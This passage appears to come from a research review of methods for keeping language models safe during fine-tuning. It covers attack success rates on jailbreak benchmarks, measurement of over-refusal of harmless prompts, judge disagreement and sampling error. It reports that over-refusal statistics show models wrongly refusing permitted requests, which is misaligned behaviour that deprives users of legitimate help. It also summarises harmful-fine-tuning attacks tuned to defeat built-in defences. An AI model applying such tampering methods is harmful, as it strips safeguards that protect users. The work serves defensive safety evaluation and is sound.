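| StrongREJECT, five templates | Giving in to jailbreaks | Vennemeyer and colleagues | StrongREJECT grader |
| XSTest, 250 harmless prompts | Over-refusal | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | WildGuard |
| OR-Bench-hard, 500 harmless prompts | Over-refusal | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | WildGuard |
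| Emergent-misalignment questions, 8 in 3 formats | Open-ended misconduct | Kaczér and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini scores for alignment and coherence |

Results reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things. XSTest contains safe prompts, which test for over-refusal, and 200 unsafe prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts, so their XSTest results measure harmful answers, not over-refusal.

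Large differences between methods tend to hold across benchmarks of the same kind. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested their Mistral models on four sets of harmful requests, and supervised replay had the lowest ASR on all four, followed by the combined method, logit distillation and plain tuning. On Llama, where the protected models had more similar scores, the order changed between benchmarks. The combined method had the lowest ASR on HarmBench (1.1%, compared with 4.9% for distillation) but a higher ASR than distillation on OR-Bench's harmful prompts (4.7% compared with 2.9%). The measured damage from plain tuning also varied by benchmark, with Llama's average ASR reaching 33.5% on HarmBench but only 12.8% on AdvBench.

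Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement on a larger scale in *TAMPERBENCH*, with 21 open models and nine ways of tampering with them. Increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety benchmarks. Correlations of this size are enough to detect badly damaged models on any of the benchmarks, but methods with similar scores could easily rank differently from one benchmark to another.

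### ASR without over-refusal

A low ASR can reflect good judgement or indiscriminate refusal, and a rise in ASR can come with fewer wrong refusals. When plain tuning raised Llama-3-8B's ASR by 32.5 points, it also cut refusals on OR-Bench-hard, which measures over-refusal, by 61.3 points. The same tuning would look like serious damage or a great improvement if only one of the two were measured.

Combining the two rates changes which of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's methods looks best. The simplest combination adds them, which treats one point of ASR as equally bad as one point of over-refusal. Lower sums are better:

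| Model | Training | ASR alone | ASR + XSTest refusals | ASR + OR-Bench-hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Plain tuning | 69.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| | Supervised replay | **1.0** | 29.0 | 67.4 |
| | Logit distillation | 46.7 | 54.6 | **64.8** |
| | Both | 7.1 | **24.4** | 67.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain tuning | 38.3 | 41.8 | **49.4** |
| | Supervised replay | **1.2** | 26.1 | 78.4 |
| | Logit distillation | 4.9 | **9.4** | 79.8 |
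| | Both | 1.4 | 11.9 | 73.7 |

Each column has a different winner on each model. With OR-Bench-hard, the best choice for Llama would be no protection at all, a conclusion few providers would accept. Equal weights are arbitrary, however. If harmful requests make up a share $h$ of a provider's traffic and suspicious-looking harmless ones a share $b$, the expected cost is proportional to

$$\text{ASR} + k \times \text{over-refusal}, \qquad k = \frac{b \times \text{cost of a wrong refusal}}{h \times \text{cost of a harmful answer}}.$$

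Suppose harmless prompts are ten times as common as harmful ones. If a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, then $k = 0.5$, and supervised replay is the best choice for Mistral on both over-refusal benchmarks. If a harmful answer is only five times as bad, then $k = 2$, and the best choice is the combined method with XSTest but plain tuning with OR-Bench-hard. To choose a method, a provider therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is and needs a benchmark that resembles the harmless requests its users send.

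XSTest and OR-Bench-hard can give opposite impressions of the same model. The original Mistral and Llama models both refused 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but on OR-Bench-hard Mistral refused 13.0% and Llama 72.4%. WildGuard classified the responses on both tests, so the difference comes from the prompts. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, plain tuning raised refusals from 16.0% to 18.0% on XSTest but lowered them from 79.0% to 60.6% on OR-Bench-hard. The XSTest change amounts to only five prompts, but the fall on OR-Bench-hard is too large to dismiss.

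Neither Cho and colleagues nor Vennemeyer and colleagues tested for over-refusal, so a ranking that compares their results with replay has to rely on attack success rate alone.

### Keyword matching, classifiers and graded judges

The simplest way to score an answer is to search it for phrases such as "I cannot". A program that counts every answer without such a phrase as a successful attack will count nonsense and unusually worded refusals as harmful. Text matching can also undercount harmful answers. A detector tested in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones, as well as most soft refusals.

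Classifiers assess the request and the answer together, but by different criteria. SORRY-Bench's judge, a Mistral-7B model trained on 2,640 human-labelled examples, assesses whether the answer fulfils the request, while Llama Guard 3 assesses whether it is unsafe. An answer that discusses a dangerous topic in general terms could therefore count as both compliant and safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the two judges on models trained on Alpaca instructions and found that compliance was generally more common than harm. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall, so the effect of longer training depended on the judge.

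The two judges that Cho and colleagues used also disagree in places. On hate-speech prompts, the HarmBench classifier flagged slightly fewer harmful answers from OpenThinker than from its starting model (5.6% compared with 6.7%), while the average DeBERTa score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 on a 0-to-4 scale. The judges disagree more about the model trained with REINFORCE++. Its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails fell from 62.6% to 38.0% according to the HarmBench classifier, but its DeBERTa score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. This run accounts for most of the average fall in ASR that the study reports for reinforcement learning, so that result depends heavily on the choice of judge.

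Graded judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so researchers must average the scores or choose a cut-off. Suppose ten answers receive 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale. The harmful share is 20% if only a 5 counts, as in Qi and colleagues' study, and 50% if a 3 is enough. If a method turned full compliance into partial compliance, so that the two 5s became 3s, the harmful share would fall to zero with the higher cut-off but stay at 50% with the lower one.

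Incoherent answers are a bigger problem because fine-tuning can produce many of them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on ARC, a set of science questions whose answers are single letters, and some models then answered safety prompts with single letters. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on ARC, but was 4.5% for the safest SafeLoRA version. Part of SafeLoRA's apparent benefit may come from keeping the answers coherent.

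Other judges handle incoherent output differently. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to treat incoherent or repetitive text as safe. Kaczér and colleagues counted incoherent answers separately. StrongREJECT's rubric should give nonsense a low score, but it does not check whether the model can still cause harm. Hossain and colleagues found that some models with high StrongREJECT scores had lost much of their general ability. Their main results therefore include only tampering that lowers a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 10% or less.

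The way invalid answers are counted can greatly change the unsafe rate. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge 311 Swahili answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4o labelled 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41.5% if invalid answers count as safe, 59.4% if they are left out and 71.7% if they count as unsafe.

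### How often judges disagree with people

The same study includes the most relevant check of a judge, because its human labels cover 300 answers from fine-tuned models. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) and *SARSteer* (2025) give enough detail to separate a judge's missed harm from its false alarms, although *SARSteer* studies models that take audio as input. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) focus on answers that are hard to judge.

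| Study | Answers with human labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* | 300 | GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, people 136 |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | 200 in each language | About 94% for a vote of three judges |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 86.7% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 90.8% |
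| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | 132 clear-cut answers, from a sample with extra judge disagreements | 78.0% for GPT-4o, 77.3% for Llama Guard |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642, all flagged as harmful by StrongREJECT | Close to chance for four judges |

The totals for fine-tuned models, 150 and 136, offer only limited reassurance. They imply at least 14 disagreements, but there could be many more if errors in the two directions cancelled out.

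*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but it divides both error counts by all 270 answers. Its other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. In *SARSteer*, the judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 opened with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative.

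The near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is consistent with the 94% agreement elsewhere because the paper's sample leaves out every answer that StrongREJECT rated as safe. Most of those are obvious refusals that any judge would classify correctly. If 900 of 1,000 answers are obvious refusals and a judge is right on 55% of the other 100, its overall accuracy is still 95.5%. But the difficult answers matter most when comparing methods, because they determine how many successful attacks each method appears to allow.

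The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers in its sample, or 78%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The lower percentage is probably correct, since the paper says the least harmful ratings were the most common. If so, people disagreed with StrongREJECT on nearly four in five of the answers it flagged as harmful. Many of these answers came from attacks that try up to 10,000 variations of a prompt, which gives them many chances to trigger a judge's mistake. The five fixed templates that Vennemeyer and colleagues used offer far fewer chances, but their ASRs were mostly between 7% and 12%, low enough that false alarms could make up a sizeable share of the recorded successes. Adding more judges may not help, because judges in the same human audit were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

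To see how judge error affects a ranking, let $p$ be the true ASR, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{measured ASR} = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If the judge flags the same share $s$ of harmful responses and the same share $f$ of safe ones for every method, its errors shrink the differences between methods but keep their order. The order can change if $f$ depends on how a model phrases its refusals. For example, suppose a method has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 4% and gives long, explanatory refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 13.7% of them, the false-alarm rate in *SARSteer*. With $s = 0.984$, its measured ASR is 17.1%. A second method with a true ASR of 10% and short refusals, of which the judge wrongly flags 1%, has a measured ASR of 10.7% and looks safer.

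Such a difference in style is plausible because supervised replay teaches the model refusals written by someone else, while distillation and KL penalties tend to keep the model's own. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay model had a measured ASR of 1.0% on Mistral, so the judge cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of its safe answers, but this does not show how many harmful answers the judge missed. They also applied the HarmBench classifier to AdvBench and two other sets, although its developers trained it to judge responses to HarmBench prompts.

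LLM judges have more trouble recognizing bad advice than open violence. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Comparisons of how much bad legal or medical advice a model learned under a KL penalty or interleaving are therefore less reliable, because the scores depend on a judge recognizing subtle errors.

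### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty, because a benchmark is only a sample of possible requests. For an ASR of $p$ on $n$ prompts, the approximate 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With the 240 HarmBench prompts, this is about 6 points at an ASR of 50% and about 3 points at 5%. The margin for the gap between two models is larger because both scores are uncertain. If the two scores are independent, it is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

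| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Margin | Gap exceeds margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before and after plain tuning, HarmBench | 5.8%, 38.3% | 32.5 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Replay and distillation on Mistral, HarmBench | 1.0%, 46.7% | 45.7 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Replay and distillation on Llama, HarmBench | 1.2%, 4.9% | 3.7 | 3.1 | Narrowly |
| Distillation and the original Mistral, HarmBench | 46.7%, 52.1% | 5.4 | 8.9 | No |
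| Adaptive KL and Constrained SFT on Qwen2.5-7B, HEx-PHI | 5.7%, 13.7% | 8.0 | 4.7 | Yes |
| Adaptive KL and Constrained SFT on Llama-3.1-8B, HEx-PHI | 3.7%, 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.1 | No |
| Plain tuning and KL penalty after GSM8K, jailbreaks | 8.5%, 11.5% | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Best and worst objective after engineering questions, jailbreaks | 10.8%, 12.4% | 1.6 | 2.5 | No |

For the scores that average three task orders, the table uses the margin for a single run, since every run used the same 240 prompts. The jailbreak margins come from the confidence intervals that Vennemeyer and colleagues published. They name a best objective for each of four datasets, but GSM8K is the only one where any gap between objectives is larger than its margin. On legal questions, the best and worst objectives differ by 0.5 points.

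These margins are often too wide because they ignore the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Only the prompts on which the verdicts differ contribute to the gap. Suppose that distillation made Mistral's answers safe on 20 prompts where the original model's were harmful, and harmful on 7 where they had been safe. The gap is 13 answers, or 5.4 points, and the margin falls from 8.9 to about 4.2, so the improvement would be larger than sampling error explains. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have released the verdict on every prompt, so the actual counts can be checked. Cho and colleagues compared answers prompt by prompt, but pairing cannot make up for a very small benchmark. One of their sets has 40 prompts, so the apparent fall in ASR there from 5.0% to 2.5% is a difference of one answer.

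Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 240 prompts, its true ASR could still be about 1.2%. Training also adds uncertainty. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprising variance in safety scores after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

### The smallest set of measurements for comparing two studies

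Two studies can be compared without sharing a training method or a customer task, provided that both report the following for the original model, the plainly tuned model and each protected model:

| Measurement | Minimum | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | ASR on the same 240 HarmBench requests, with the same classifier | Mistaking easier prompts or a lenient judge for a safer model |
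| Over-refusal | XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and 500 from OR-Bench-hard | Rewarding indiscriminate refusal |
| Task performance | Score on the new task, with the rule for choosing the checkpoint | Rewarding a method that stops the model from learning |
| Coherence | Share of incoherent answers to the safety prompts | Mistaking nonsense for harm or for safety |
| Judge error | Blind human labels for up to 100 answers judged harmful and 100 judged safe, for each method | Mistaking a style of refusal for a difference in safety |
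| Individual results | Every prompt, answer and verdict, with the sampling temperature and system prompt | Treating sampling error as a difference between methods |

A study of jailbreaks or emergent misalignment would add its own prompts to this set, because none of these measurements covers those failures.

A paper can truthfully report very different results for the same method, depending on how it chooses the checkpoint. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with SafeLoRA, the safest checkpoint gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time and solved 49.7% of the problems, while the most accurate one gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time and solved 67.8%.

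The set requires 990 answers per model, which in most cases takes far less computing than the training. Human labelling costs more, and labelling 100 answers gives only a rough check. If people find no harm in 100 answers judged safe, as many as 3% of all such answers could still be harmful. If a study can add only one thing to its usual scores, it should be the model's answers. Another team can then score those answers and its own with the same judge, without repeating any training.

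## Whether results hold across training settings, random seeds and model sizes

A poorly trained baseline can exaggerate the benefit of a defence. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause most of the safety loss in benign fine-tuning, and that better settings preserve refusals without a KL penalty or safety data. If so, part of the benefit credited to KL regularization and replay would disappear against a well-tuned baseline. The ranking of methods could also change with the random seed or model size.

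### Better settings for plain fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 14,400 everyday instructions and answers from the Dolly dataset. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps. Accumulation adds up the gradients of several batches before each update, so it works much like a larger batch. Because gentler settings slow learning, they trained those runs for more epochs and checked the models' instruction following on MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, counting every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful.

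Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation steps each reduced the attack success rate (ASR) at similar MT-Bench scores, on both Llama-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The best combination cut Llama-2's ASR from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised its MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89. Its average safety rating from GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, improved less, from 1.59 to 1.34. That closed 43% of the gap to the safest score, while ASR fell by 71%.

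The next table adds two other models trained on Dolly. A-GEM uses stored safety examples to block updates that would raise the loss on those examples. EMA, Kim and colleagues' own method, averages the weights during training.

| Model | Training | AdvBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Compliance with harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary settings | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| | Best settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
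| | A-GEM | 0.6% | 43.9% | 67.6% |
| | EMA | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary settings | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| | Best settings | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| | A-GEM | 2.5% | 54.5% | 78.6% |
| | EMA | 3.1% | 70.6% | 87.6% |
| Phi-3-3B | Ordinary settings | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| | Best settings | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% |
| | A-GEM | 4.6% | 49.5% | 76.7% |
| | EMA | 1.5% | 49.4% | 78.6% |

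Better training settings alone achieved 69% to 82% of A-GEM's reduction in ASR on AdvBench, but only 47% to 64% on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks. On Llama-2, ordinary replay did no better than good settings, with an ASR of 4.8% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 9.8% after Alpaca, compared with 4.6% and 8.1% for the best-tuned runs. However, finding those settings takes many trial runs, and the tuned models' compliance with harmless prompts was 5 to 9 percentage points lower, so part of the gain is a general increase in refusals.

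Smaller steps may help because they keep the model closer to its original weights. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues added random noise to those weights, and refusals disappeared at a noise level that had only a modest effect on MT-Bench scores. ASR also tended to rise with the distance between the tuned and original weights. A low learning rate and a KL penalty both limit how far a model moves, so their benefits may overlap.

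After fine-tuning on some datasets, ASR is so low that a defence has little or no room to reduce it. Llama-2's ASR was 0.0% after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and 0.2% after 50,000.

### How much of the gain from KL and replay better settings could explain

Gentle training can keep a model near its starting ASR, but nothing in it pushes ASR lower. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, better settings could therefore explain at most the part of each improvement that lies above the starting model's ASR:

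| Model | Method | ASR reduction compared with plain tuning | Most that better settings could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Supervised replay | 68.6 points | 17.5 points (26%) |
| | Logit distillation | 22.9 points | 17.5 points (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised replay | 37.1 points | 32.5 points (88%) |
| | Logit distillation | 33.4 points | 32.5 points (97%) |

Distillation and a KL penalty keep a model close to its starting behaviour, as very gentle fine-tuning would. Better training settings cannot explain most of supervised replay's effect on Mistral. The true shares explained by settings are probably smaller than these limits, because the models still have to learn three tasks.

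The KL results on subtly harmful data also need a better baseline. Kaczér and colleagues tried five KL coefficients but list only one learning rate, $10^{-4}$. A lower rate might also have reduced general misalignment, perhaps while limiting learning of the narrow task by the same amount. Testing this would require giving fine-tuning without the penalty as many trial runs as fine-tuning with it, then comparing the two at equal task scores.

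Kim and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a KL penalty, but they do include an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 16.0% to 14.4% after fine-tuning on Dolly, and not at all after Alpaca. After fine-tuning on the ten obedient-agent conversations, their best settings reduced ASR from 45.8% to zero with no change in MT-Bench score, but a model that had failed to learn the persona would give the same result.

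### Averaging the weights during training

EMA stands for exponential moving average. After each update, the trainer combines the running average with the new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t .$$

Averaging at every update with $\eta = 0.25$ gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.7% on Llama-2 after fine-tuning on Dolly, without safety data. The result depends heavily on the settings. With $\eta = 0.01$, ASR was 10.2%, and with $\eta = 0.4$ it was zero, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29. Averaging at every fifth update gave an ASR of 12.1%.

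Kim and colleagues credit the gain to the influence of the original weights, but under the printed formula those weights soon have almost no influence. With $\eta = 0.25$, their share of the average is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%, after five updates, and one pass over Dolly at EMA's batch size of 8 takes about 1,800. If the trainer also copies the average back into the model after each update, an update of size $\Delta$ becomes $(1-\eta)\Delta$, which is the same as lowering the learning rate by a quarter. Neither version seems enough to cut ASR from 16.0% to 2.7%.

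The code may work differently, for example by averaging with the original model at every update, which would pull the weights very strongly back toward that model. If every update moved the weights by the same amount in the same direction, the model would settle $(1-\eta)/\eta = 3$ updates away from where it started. EMA would then be another way to limit distance from the original model. Until it is clear how the code works, the experiment is better evidence for choosing training settings carefully than for averaging.

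### Settings chosen to defeat a defence

An attacker can also search for training settings that defeat a defence. Hossain and colleagues tested defences that developers build into a model before release, searching 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. Most defences then had little effect. With Booster and three others, the average harmfulness score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

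The same defence can appear effective against a weaker attack. With settings tuned for the weaker attack, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every tested version of the two defences.

A customer of a fine-tuning service can vary fewer settings, but can still choose the data and often the number of epochs. The studies of KL penalties and replay tested a few fixed choices of data and epochs, so a determined customer might be able to make a model less safe than their results show.

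### Variation between training runs

The random seed controls chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated their four main conditions with three seeds for one task order. The table compares the variation between these seeds with the variation between three task orders at a single seed. Each entry is a mean ASR with its standard deviation.

| Model | Training | Three seeds, one task order | One seed, three task orders |
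|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Plain tuning | 75.3 ± 1.3% | 69.6 ± 10.1% |
| | Supervised replay | 1.1 ± 1.0% | 1.0 ± 0.9% |
| | Logit distillation | 45.4 ± 1.8% | 46.7 ± 3.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain tuning | 41.0 ± 2.5% | 38.3 ± 16.8% |
| | Supervised replay | 1.5 ± 0.6% | 1.2 ± 0.4% |
| | Logit distillation | 4.2 ± 2.2% | 4.9 ± 1.7% |

Changing the seed could not plausibly reverse the 44-point gap between replay and distillation on Mistral. On Llama the gap is only 2.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points based on three seeds per method, so chance differences between runs could explain it even without the sampling error from a limited set of prompts.

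Over-refusal varied more, with standard deviations of up to 4.7 points on OR-Bench-hard. In this task order, Llama refused 83.8% of the harmless prompts after replay and 72.5% after distillation, but the gap averaged only about 2 points over three task orders. For plain tuning, task order affected the attack success rate far more than the seed, so a study with many seeds but one task order could greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

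Routine choices in the training code can also change attack success rates (ASR). The plain runs grouped examples of similar length and made 936 updates per task. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado switched to the replay runs' batching and their 1,032 updates, without any replay loss, mean ASR rose from 38.3% to 41.7% on Llama and from 69.6% to 71.2% on Mistral. This is consistent with the variation that Fraser and colleagues reported. A shift of 3 points is too small to overturn the main result here, but it is as large as the gap between KL regularization and plain tuning on GSM8K in Vennemeyer and colleagues' study.

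Replay can be much less stable than it was on Mistral and Llama. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained Gemma-2 2B on financial data with replay and got ASRs of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% from three seeds. Plain tuning averaged 4.3%. A single run could therefore have suggested either that replay helped or that it destroyed the model's refusals. Researchers can't detect this instability from the loss on held-out task data, which barely varied between seeds in most of the study's configurations.

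### Small models on which replay raised ASR

Paramkusham ran 216 experiments in which TinyLlama 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma-2 2B were fine-tuned with LoRA on healthcare, legal or financial tasks. Attack success rate (ASR) was the share of 200 HarmBench requests that a model answered without a refusal phrase. On the two models with safety training, plain fine-tuning raised ASR by 3.3 points on average, and ASR was 9.6 points higher with replay than with plain fine-tuning. The largest difference came after healthcare training on Gemma, where ASR was 11.8% with plain fine-tuning and 56.5% with replay.

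The replay data explain this better than model size does. They came from the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset, and most were helpful answers rather than refusals. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on such responses alone, ASR rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. Fang and colleagues had seen similar damage in larger models when the replay data were poor. TinyLlama refused none of the requests before training, so replay could not reduce its refusals, and the same data lowered its ASR by about 5 points.

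The training settings also differed between the methods. The replay runs used batches of 16 examples instead of 32. For law and finance, they also used all the task data, while the plain runs stopped at 15,000 examples. The replay runs therefore made about 2,500 updates on healthcare and 13,100 on law, compared with about 900 and 1,400 for the plain runs. Kim and colleagues found that smaller batches can reduce safety by themselves, so these runs do not isolate the effect of replay.

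Another of the study's methods shows how much the implementation can matter. Paramkusham trained a separate LoRA adapter on safety data and merged it into each task adapter. If the task adapter's matrices are $A_d$ and $B_d$ and the safety adapter's are $A_s$ and $B_s$, the intended update (leaving out scaling factors) is $B_dA_d + \lambda B_sA_s$ with $\lambda = 0.5$. An earlier version of the code added the matrices before multiplying them:

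$$(B_d+\lambda B_s)(A_d+\lambda A_s) = B_dA_d + \lambda\,(B_dA_s + B_sA_d) + \lambda^2 B_sA_s .$$

This halves the weight of the safety update and adds two terms that belong to neither adapter. The earlier code also left out part of the safety adapter. Compared with plain tuning, the earlier code raised the attack success rate (ASR) on the two safety-trained models by 9.1 points, while the corrected version raised it by 1.3 points.

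A scoring mistake had an even larger effect. The first refusal detector did not recognize curly apostrophes, so it measured Llama's attack success rate after legal training as 70.2% instead of 10.2%.

### Which results carry over to other sizes

A method can remain useful at another size without keeping its place in the ranking, so the table separates these two questions.

| Study | Models | Direction of the effect | Ranking of methods |
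|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczér and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Held: KL and interleaving both greatly reduced misalignment | Changed: KL overtook Interleaving++ on three of four datasets |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Held for instruction-tuned models: reinforcement learning raised ASR slightly | Unknown: the supervised models were all 32B |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Held: both defences prevented most of the damage | Held: adaptive KL had a lower ASR than Constrained SFT |
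| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Five models, 2B to 9B | Unsettled for KL and jailbreaks | Unsettled: most gaps on the main 8B model were within sampling error |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Gemma-2-9B, compared with 7B and 8B models | Held: replay and distillation prevented the rise in ASR | Held for over-refusal, too close to call for ASR |
| Paramkusham | Three models, 1B to 2.6B | Did not hold for replay on safety-trained models | Not comparable: different replay data |
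| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-3B | Held: better settings reduced ASR | Partly held: EMA beat A-GEM on AdvBench only on Phi |

Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of model size. For example, Cho and colleagues used a KL coefficient ten times as large for their 32B model as for their 7B models. Goel and colleagues got their result by training only on harmful examples, and they found almost no difference between the methods on their two Llama models.

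The Gemma-2-9B check used one seed, and its full comparison covered only one task order, the one in which plain tuning did the most damage. After plain tuning in that order, the model answered 15.4% of the HarmBench requests harmfully, compared with an average of 8.5% over all six orders. The rate was 1.2% after supervised replay, 2.1% after distillation and 2.5% after the combination, a spread of three answers out of 240. Replay and distillation differed more clearly in over-refusal. Gemma refused 91.6% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts after replay and 82.4% after distillation, compared with 79.0% before training.

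### KL and interleaving at 32 billion parameters

Kaczér and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the same settings as for the 7B model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and, in the last column, the percentage of incoherent answers.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Average, 32B | Average, 7B | Incoherent, 32B |
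|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.18 | 40.83 | 35.42 | 40.83 | 30.3 | 18.8 | 7.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.00 | 5.83 | 2.50 | 2.92 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Random interleaving | 0.83 | 3.21 | 11.33 | 5.26 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Interleaving++ | 0.33 | 4.01 | 7.89 | 5.68 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.63 | 4.50 | 5.79 | 6.25 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| Persona vectors | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

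At 7B, Interleaving++ produced fewer misaligned answers than the KL penalty on all four datasets, but at 32B the KL penalty did better on every dataset except legal advice. Kaczér and colleagues describe the trends as similar at both sizes. The overall benefit was similar, but the ranking of the two methods changed. The 32B model gave no incoherent answers with the KL penalty, while with Interleaving++ it was no more coherent than when trained without a defence.

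The KL penalty also suppressed the narrow behaviour in the 32B model, as it did at 7B. With the penalty, 37.7% of the 32B model's answers to medical questions were misaligned after medical training, compared with 59.2% with Interleaving++ and 64.3% without a defence.

The reversal is based on single training runs and probably on a small sample. All the KL percentages for general questions at 32B are multiples of 1/240, which suggests about 240 answers, a tenth as many as for most of the 7B results. If the answers are independent, the KL penalty's lead over Interleaving++ is still larger than sampling error on medical data, but only slightly larger on security data. The differences on code and legal data are too small to interpret.

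Using the same settings at both sizes may also have put interleaving at a disadvantage. Without a defence, the 32B model became misaligned much more often, so adding 5% good examples may no longer have been enough. When Kaczér and colleagues added 50%, misalignment fell substantially, and Interleaving++ did much better than random interleaving. Inoculation prompting worked better at the larger size without any adjustment, reducing misalignment by 39% at 7B and 85% at 32B, about as much as Interleaving++.

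### Larger models and full-weight tuning

A larger model isn't inherently harder to make unsafe. In preliminary experiments by Hossain and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and under a second attack they scored 0.88 and 0.89 respectively. These models had no added defence, so the results don't show whether a KL penalty or replay would protect a 70B model better than a smaller one.

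In the studies compared here, the KL and replay experiments use models of up to 32B parameters, and the tests of constrained reinforcement learning use models of up to 8B. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also list reasoning models and longer sequences of tasks as untested. A provider that fine-tunes a much larger model would have to run its own comparison, with separate settings for each method.

Most of the comparisons use LoRA, so full-weight tuning is also largely untested. On Llama-2, Kim and colleagues measured an AdvBench attack success rate of 3.7% with LoRA and 16.0% with full-weight tuning at ordinary settings. A defence might prevent more damage in full-weight tuning than the LoRA experiments suggest. But better settings reduced the full-weight rate to 4.6%, so they might also remove much of the extra damage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the LoRA rank at 16 throughout, so the effect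 of larger adapters is also unknown.

Full-weight tuning also increases the memory or storage that a KL penalty needs. It overwrites the original weights, so the trainer can no longer get the reference model's outputs by switching off an adapter and must use either stored outputs or a frozen second copy of the model. At 16 bits per weight, that copy takes about 64 GB for a 32B model and 140 GB for a 70B model. Replay with written answers needs no second model during training.
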